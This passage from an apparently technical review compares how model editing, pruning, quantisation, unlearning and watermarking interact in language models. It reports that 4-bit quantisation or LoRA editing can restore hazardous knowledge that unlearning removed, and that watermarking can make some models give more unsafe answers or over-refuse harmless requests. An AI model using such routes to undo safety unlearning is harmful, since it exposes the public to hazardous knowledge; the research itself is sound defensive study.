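In one example, Wanda pruned 25% of a model's weights and MEMIT made 50 edits. Edit success was 0.946 with pruning first and 0.701 with editing first. The order-free error is 1 − 0.946 = 0.054, and the order sensitivity is 0.946 − 0.701 = 0.245. MMLU accuracy was 59% in both orders, so a general test would not have shown the difference.

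Neither order-free error nor order sensitivity compares the result with each method alone, as the single-defence baseline does. The unmodified model scores 62% on MMLU, so a combination that leaves this score unchanged still has an order-free error of 0.38. Order sensitivity can be low because both orders fail. A model's owner also can't always choose the better order. If a company publishes an edited model and a user later compresses it, only the result with editing first matters.

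### Editing and compression

The table shows edit success on Llama-3 8B, with 25% of weights pruned or the remaining precision reduced from 16 bits to 4.

| Editing method | Compression | Editing alone | Editing first | Compression first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Wanda | 89% | 70% | 95% |
| MEMIT | AWQ | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| MEMIT | GPTQ | 89% | 84% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ | 99% | 95% | 99% |
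| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 99% | 79% | 44% |
| LoRA | AWQ | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 100% | 58% | 21% |

AWQ did little harm in either order, but GPTQ destroyed many of the edits made by fine-tuning and LoRA. Both methods quantise to 4 bits, so predicting the result requires knowing which method is used.

The drop to 70% for MEMIT and Wanda is less convincing than it looks. Heavier pruning should do more damage, but edit success was higher after pruning 35% of the weights (85%) and 45% (75%). The order of the two methods made almost no difference on Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat, and a difference of about five points on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B. The reported standard error of 0.03 measures variation between batches of edits, so it wouldn't reflect a fault in one compression run.

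Most compressed models have to be decompressed before they can be edited, so in the "compression first" order Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again after the edit. Because these models were compressed both before and after editing, comparing the two orders doesn't fully separate the effect of a later step from that of an earlier one.

### Unlearning combined with editing

RMU combined well with all three editing methods. RMU alone lowered WMDP accuracy from 58% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When it was combined with an editing method, accuracy stayed between 28% and 32% and at least 96% of the edits succeeded, whichever was applied first. This held even when RMU and MEMIT changed the same layers. However, the edits and the hazardous questions concerned different topics, so the test doesn't cover edits to a topic the model is supposed to forget.

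Gradient difference was much more sensitive to order. When it followed an edit, edit success fell to between 32% and 53%, depending on the editing method. When editing came after unlearning, edit success was at least 93%, but editing with LoRA undid the unlearning. WMDP accuracy rose from 26% to 54%, close to the original 58%, although the edits were unrelated to hazardous knowledge. Testing only the edits would have missed this. Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that editing doesn't disrupt forgetting except with gradient ascent, but the LoRA result in their table contradicts this.

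They also combined Wanda, RMU and MEMIT in all six orders.

| Order | Edit success, base model | WMDP accuracy, base model | Edit success, instruction-tuned | WMDP accuracy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 99.2% | 30.8% | 86.7% | 31.5% |
| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 95.9% | 31.3% | 99.1% | 34.7% |
| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 26.4% |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 94.7% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 26.3% |
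| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 99.5% | 27.6% | 94.6% | 27.0% |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 99.5% | 28.0% | 91.5% | 27.4% |

Combining three interventions did not ruin the model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues advise compressing first, then unlearning, then editing. The table gives this advice little support, since unlearning was weakest in both models when pruning came first, and average edit success was higher when editing came first than when it came last. The 99.5% edit success for MEMIT, Wanda and RMU also makes the earlier 70% for MEMIT and Wanda more doubtful, because unlearning is unlikely to repair lost edits.

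### Compression after unlearning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that compressing a model by quantisation can restore knowledge it seemed to have forgotten. They applied several unlearning methods to two seven-billion-parameter models, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels, and then quantised the results. For methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the share of unwanted knowledge that remained rose from an average of 21% to 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits changed little.

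One test gives the model the beginning of a passage from the novels and scores how closely its continuation matches the original text. The original model scored 99.8. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers, reduced this to 13.0, slightly below the 14.3 scored by a model never trained on the novels. After 4-bit quantisation, the unlearned model scored 75.6, which was 89% of the quantised original model's score of 85.3.

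The explanation lies in rounding. A simple method of quantising a weight *w* to *N* bits is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200, so the rounding step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change survives. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to protect the model's other abilities, and 4-bit rounding removes many of them.

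Some small changes cross a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 2 leaves about 92% of them at the same 4-bit value and moves the other 8% by a full step. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar account of why small updates tend to disappear.

Rounding could also explain why GPTQ did more damage when it came first. After one round of quantisation, every weight sits exactly on a permitted value. If the permitted values stay the same, compressing the model again undoes any edit that moved a weight by less than half a step. RMU fits this pattern, with WMDP accuracy of 27% when GPTQ came after RMU and 45% when it came before. AWQ did not show the same loss, so rounding is at most part of the explanation.

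### Why the unlearning studies disagree

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that quantising a model after RMU did not recover the unlearned knowledge. WMDP accuracy was 29% before quantisation, 29% after 4-bit AWQ and 27% after 4-bit GPTQ. Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion, and attribute the difference to the earlier study neglecting the model's other abilities. That explanation doesn't fit RMU, which includes a term to preserve those abilities and kept MMLU accuracy at 57%, down from 62%.

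The unlearning method and the test are more likely reasons. RMU disturbs a model's internal signals, while Zhang and colleagues mainly used methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text. They also tested models on completing passages and answering questions in their own words, whereas WMDP is multiple choice.

Later results are also mixed. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), the knowledge left in models unlearned on the news data rose from about 13% to 54% after 4-bit quantisation. But the method in *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit quantisation made the model somewhat less useful. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that further training could restore the forgotten knowledge in a Yi-6B model, but 4-bit quantisation did not. That model had forgotten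 so drastically that small changes to its weights made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent recovery by making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With this repair, the passage score for the method above was 16.6 before quantisation and 16.4 after. For another unlearning method, the repair reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. Larger changes survive quantisation better, but they can damage knowledge that the owner wants to keep.

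### Output watermarks and safety training

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) examines how watermarks that identify text as machine-made affect safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It tests two watermarks on seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

The first watermark, KGW, uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark part of the vocabulary as green before each new word. It then adds a bonus to the scores of the green words, and a detector checks whether a text contains unusually many green words. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green word's probability relative to a non-green word by e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model would begin its answer with a refusal 80% of the time and with agreement 20% of the time. The refusal rate falls to 35% if only the agreeing word is green and rises to 97% if only the refusing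 word is green.

Verma and colleagues found that with watermarking, Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, but its unsafe answers increased by 1.2% with KGW and 3.9% with Gumbel, the second watermark. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, mainly because it became overcautious. Its refusals of harmless requests increased by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel. Counting only unsafe answers would have made this overcaution look like an improvement in safety.

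The Gumbel result is surprising because that watermark should preserve the probability of every answer when averaged over all possible keys. It uses the key and the preceding words to generate the random numbers that pick the next word. The result may arise because the text just before an answer is often the same, so one key would push the first word of many answers in the same direction. If so, another key could make the same model less cautious, and a test would need several keys to measure the watermark's typical effect.

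To reverse the loss of truthfulness and safety caused by watermarking, Verma and colleagues generated two to four watermarked answers and used a separate scoring model to select the best. This largely restored both properties and barely changed detection. With KGW on Llama, for example, the detector missed 6.4% of watermarked texts instead of 6.5%. But selecting the best of several answers would probably improve a model without a watermark too. Comparing models with and without a watermark, using the same number of answers for each, would show how much of the loss remains.

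### Several watermarks in one image

Two watermarks can also share a single output. In *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested eight image watermarks, each of which hides a short coded message in the pixels. They applied the watermarks in pairs, in both orders, to 1,020 photographs. In most pairs a detector could still read both messages, although the researchers had expected the second to erase the first.

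Two watermarks made with the same method never coexisted, and two closely related versions of one watermark also overwrote each other. In some unrelated pairs, the second watermark reduced the accuracy of the first by up to 76%. Two watermarks always lowered image quality more than one did. When the researchers weakened both watermarks to compensate, they could read fewer messages, though most pairs still coexisted to some degree.

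Newer watermarks give similar results. *Made to Measure* (2026) reports that three watermarks stayed readable on 100 images whatever order they were added in, but the test included no attacks or edits. In *Signpost Watermarking* (2026), most pairs also coexisted, but one combination reduced the share of correctly read bits to 72% (guessing would give 50%).

### How far the classifier results carry over

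The clearest parallel with classifiers is that a later change can override an earlier one, as when gradient difference destroyed edits or rounding reversed unlearning. But MEMIT and RMU each worked about as well when followed by AWQ as they did alone. Def\Con's rule for defences at the same stage would wrongly predict a conflict in both cases, because compressing an edited or unlearned model changes the whole model. Whether a later step disturbs what the earlier one relies on therefore matters more than how much it changes.

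These experiments didn't test several other mechanisms found in classifiers. None combined private training with a model watermark, so they can't show whether clipping also stops a language model from memorising its owner's triggers. They also didn't test whether adversarial training makes a language model's training data easier to identify, or whether a fingerprint survives editing and compression.

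The models were small by current standards. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used models with one to nine billion parameters, and the largest in any of these studies had 27 billion. All of them came out between 2023 and 2025, and none was a frontier model of 2026. The results can't simply be extrapolated to larger models, because size doesn't have a consistent effect. Within one family of models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Verma and colleagues found that larger models' safety scores were less sensitive to KGW but more sensitive to Gumbel.
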